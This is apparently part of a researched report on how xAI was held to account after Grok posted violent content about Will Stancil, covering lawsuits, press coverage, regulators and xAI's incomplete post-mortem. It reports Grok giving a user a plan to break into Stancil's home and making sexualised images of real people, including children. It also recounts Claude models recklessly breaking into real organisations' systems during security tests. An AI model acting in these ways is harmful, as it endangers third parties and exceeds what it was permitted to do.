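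Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI in the High Court in London on 3 June 2026 for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, after users had Grok make sexualised images of her. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, calls it the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for its tool's output. No ruling has been reported. British data protection law covers written information about an identifiable person as well as pictures, so the same argument could in principle apply to text. That argument would have done little for Stancil, because the United States has no equivalent national law.

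The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies misled people about their safeguards, and it cites Grok's published system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The cases are too new for a ruling. A deception claim can cover text as well as images, but it requires a false promise, and xAI had marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer questions that other AI systems reject. That marketing would have been more useful to Stancil as evidence that the company chose weaker limits.

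In July 2026 xAI sued a user, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of xAI's terms. According to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026), it appears to be the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI could make the same claim against the people who asked for violent posts about Stancil, if its terms prohibited their requests. But a user's breach of contract would not clear xAI, because a court can hold both the user and the company responsible for the same harm.

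Congress could make such claims easier. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Stancil was a third party, and xAI maintains that it never intended the posts. A court would still have to decide whether writing a reply counts as an action, and whether a reply was unintended if it gave a user what he asked for. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

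## Who held xAI to account outside the courts?

Journalists did more than any official body to hold xAI to account for the posts about Stancil. They documented what Grok had written, but got few answers from the company. No regulator seems to have acted over those posts. The governments that objected in July 2025 did so over other things Grok had written, and the much larger official response of 2026 was about sexualised images.

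### How the press covered Stancil

Minnesota news outlets focused on Stancil. KARE 11 broadcast its interview with him on the evening of 9 July. TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* reports that the station described far-right users who already sent him constant hate messages and now had Grok's help. The Minnesota Star Tribune published a column by Jennifer Brooks on 10 July that connected the posts to the killing of Melissa Hortman. MPR News published an interview the next day.

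Saeedy's article in The Wall Street Journal also opens with Stancil, who looked at his phone on Tuesday and found Grok telling people how to break into his house. The Advocate, a national LGBTQ+ magazine, based its headline on the same post.

Most other national reports treated the violence as a detail of the Hitler story. NPR gave it half a sentence, about users who prompted Grok to produce "violent rape narratives", and did not name Stancil. In PolitiFact that same week, Czopek reviewed Grok's most notable failures of 2025 and left Stancil out. At CNN, Morrow and Eadicicco named him and described what had happened. Gold's CNN report on the apology that Saturday did not mention him, although its headline refers to "violent" posts.

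The emphasis is understandable, since a chatbot on a major social network had recommended a second Holocaust, but it probably affected what reporters asked. PolitiFact, for example, asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech. If anyone asked how the company would stop Grok from helping a stranger get into a named person's home, no answer has appeared.

Reporters found the changes to Grok's public prompt and preserved the wording of many posts before X deleted them. They could not find out what had happened inside xAI, because the company seldom replied. NPR got no reply from X or xAI, and PolitiFact got none from xAI. CNN and the Star Tribune wrote that they had asked for comment, but printed none. MPR News had only the Grok account's public statement about removing "inappropriate posts". xAI could therefore choose what to disclose and did not have to answer follow-up questions.

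A Washington Post story republished by The Spokesman-Review addressed the question of blame by pointing out that an employee who went on an antisemitic tirade like Grok's would soon lose their job, whereas xAI had deleted some posts and suggested that the software needed adjusting.

### Incident 1198

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI that volunteers and editors compile largely from news reports, also covers the case. Its entry, *Incident 1198*, concerns Stancil specifically. It lists xAI as the alleged developer and deployer of the system, and Stancil, the public and Grok's users among those harmed.

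The entry has only two reports, from the Star Tribune and MPR News, while the entry for Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025 has 22. Comparing the incidents by these counts would understate the coverage of Stancil's case, which the Journal and CNN also reported.

Software classified the incident as "exposure to toxic content", listed AI as the main cause and labelled the harm "unintentional". These labels aren't findings about xAI. They also don't fit the break-in post well, because a user asked for a plan to enter Stancil's home and got one. The same scheme's category for malicious actors and misuse seems closer.

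### What the post-mortem left out

xAI deserves some credit for its post-mortem. Within four days it had apologised, given the time and cause of the failure, quoted the instructions at fault and listed its repairs. It also put the new system prompt on GitHub, where outsiders could check it. When xAI changed the prompt again on 15 July, Willison could quote the new line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Many AI companies did not publish their prompts at all.

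xAI did not say who had approved Monday night's update, or why old instructions were still stored where an update could pick them up. Software post-mortems commonly leave out names, with good reason, since engineers are more likely to report mistakes if they do not expect public blame. They still normally explain how a faulty change got through review, but xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed this one.

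The company did not explain the delay on 8 July either. Its staff noticed bad replies that morning, but at least three hours passed before it disabled the account. xAI wrote that it did so because of "increased abusive usage", which makes the users sound like the main problem.

xAI also gave no number of posts, although it and X were best placed to count them. Its apology did not name Stancil or offer him anything, such as copies of the deleted posts or help with his security. He had talked publicly about suing, so xAI's lawyers may have advised it to avoid mentioning him. It could have contacted him privately, but no report says that it did.

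An account by the rival AI company Anthropic shows what a fuller disclosure can contain. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic gave the number of test records it had searched (about 141,000 at first and 481 million later), notified all the affected parties, and admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for an outside investigation. Its earlier account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but by September Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless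 and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic had failed to notice the break-ins until a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. It also spent more than a month on the second account, whereas xAI published its post-mortem in four days, but xAI could have published a second account too and does not seem to have done so.

### The promises xAI made in May

Less than two months before the posts about Stancil, xAI had promised to prevent harmful changes to Grok's prompt. On 14 May 2025, @grok spent several hours answering questions about baseball, taxes and other subjects by bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media asked xAI for an explanation and did not get one. According to Platformer, the company ignored reporters for more than a day. It then blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt that had bypassed its code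 review, but did not say who had made the change.

xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Each of these measures should have made the events of July less likely:

- Publishing the prompts did not expose the faulty instructions, because at least one of them never appeared in the public copy.
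- The new review rule covered changes to the prompt, but the instructions came back through an update to other software. The rule may not have applied to that update, or someone may have reviewed it and missed the problem.
- A monitoring team working through the night should have had a chance to notice the bad replies before morning, if xAI had hired one by then.

When xAI announced further safeguards in July, it did not explain what had become of the ones it had promised in May.

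In February, users had found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He told X users that the system was "working as it should" because xAI had removed the line once people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). That is a fair defence of publishing prompts, but it is less reassuring about xAI's own checks, since users found the problem first.

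xAI was also slow to publish evidence about its models. It released Grok 4 the day after the Stancil posts, and on 17 July Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not answered questions about whether a system card existed. A system card is a report on a model's tests and risks, and other leading developers usually publish one, though Google and OpenAI had also released models before theirs were ready. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

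### From violent text to sexualised images

Nobody seems to have reported another wave of violent posts about Stancil after July, so xAI's repair may well have fixed the immediate problem. But within six months users were again getting @grok to degrade real people in public.

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Some asked it to add blood and bruises. Grok posted the results as replies, as it had with the text about Stancil. Some of the pictures showed children. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January 2026. Reports of Grok undressing women in photographs had first appeared in May 2025, so xAI had had months of warning.

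The company's response was less contrite than it had been in July. Reporters who asked for comment received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". On 9 January xAI stopped @grok from posting images for users without a paid subscription, although everyone could still make them with other tools. On 14 January it announced that users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing. Some users still could, and journalists were finding new sexualised images from Grok in June.

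The instructions that xAI removed in July cannot explain this. Users were asking an image tool to edit photographs, which it was built to do, and xAI had not set strong enough limits on whose photographs they could edit. xAI had fixed a fault in the prompt but still gave people who never used Grok little protection from those who did. That makes it harder to see the Stancil posts as an isolated accident with a purely technical cause.

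### What regulators did

In July 2025 the official reaction came mostly from abroad. NPR reported that Turkey had blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. Both governments were reacting to what Grok had written about their own politicians. No American authority seems to have opened an inquiry into the posts about Stancil. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI.

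Regulators acted much faster on the images. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI committed to removing certain tools, which suggests that the threat of losing a country's users worked better than complaints. Britain's communications regulator, the European Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and California's attorney general all opened investigations. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

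French prosecutors went further, searching X's Paris offices in February and summoning Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. Their investigation also covers Holocaust denial, so regulators have not looked only at pictures.

On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general from American states and territories, including Minnesota's, sent xAI a joint letter about sexualised images made with Grok. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026), they noted that xAI had advertised Grok's permissiveness and wrote that the ability to make such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". They acknowledged that the company's recent limits appeared to have reduced the number of these images, and asked for proof that the limits would last. They also wanted xAI to delete existing images, act against the users who had made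 them, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content.

Similar measures would have helped Stancil in July 2025, especially a way to stop Grok from writing about him at strangers' request. The attorneys general did not ask for one. Their letter was about intimate images and child abuse material, where they could cite specific laws.

### Devin Kim's allegations

*xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) reports that Devin Kim, who says he lost his job over his safety complaints, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government, Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety.

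eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that his warnings included the risk that Grok would spread discrimination or information about weapons. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to the allegations, and no court has tested them. If Kim is right, xAI dismissed an engineer for pressing it on safety only two months after it had promised better safeguards, and about three months before the flood of sexualised images. But his reported warnings do not mention Stancil.
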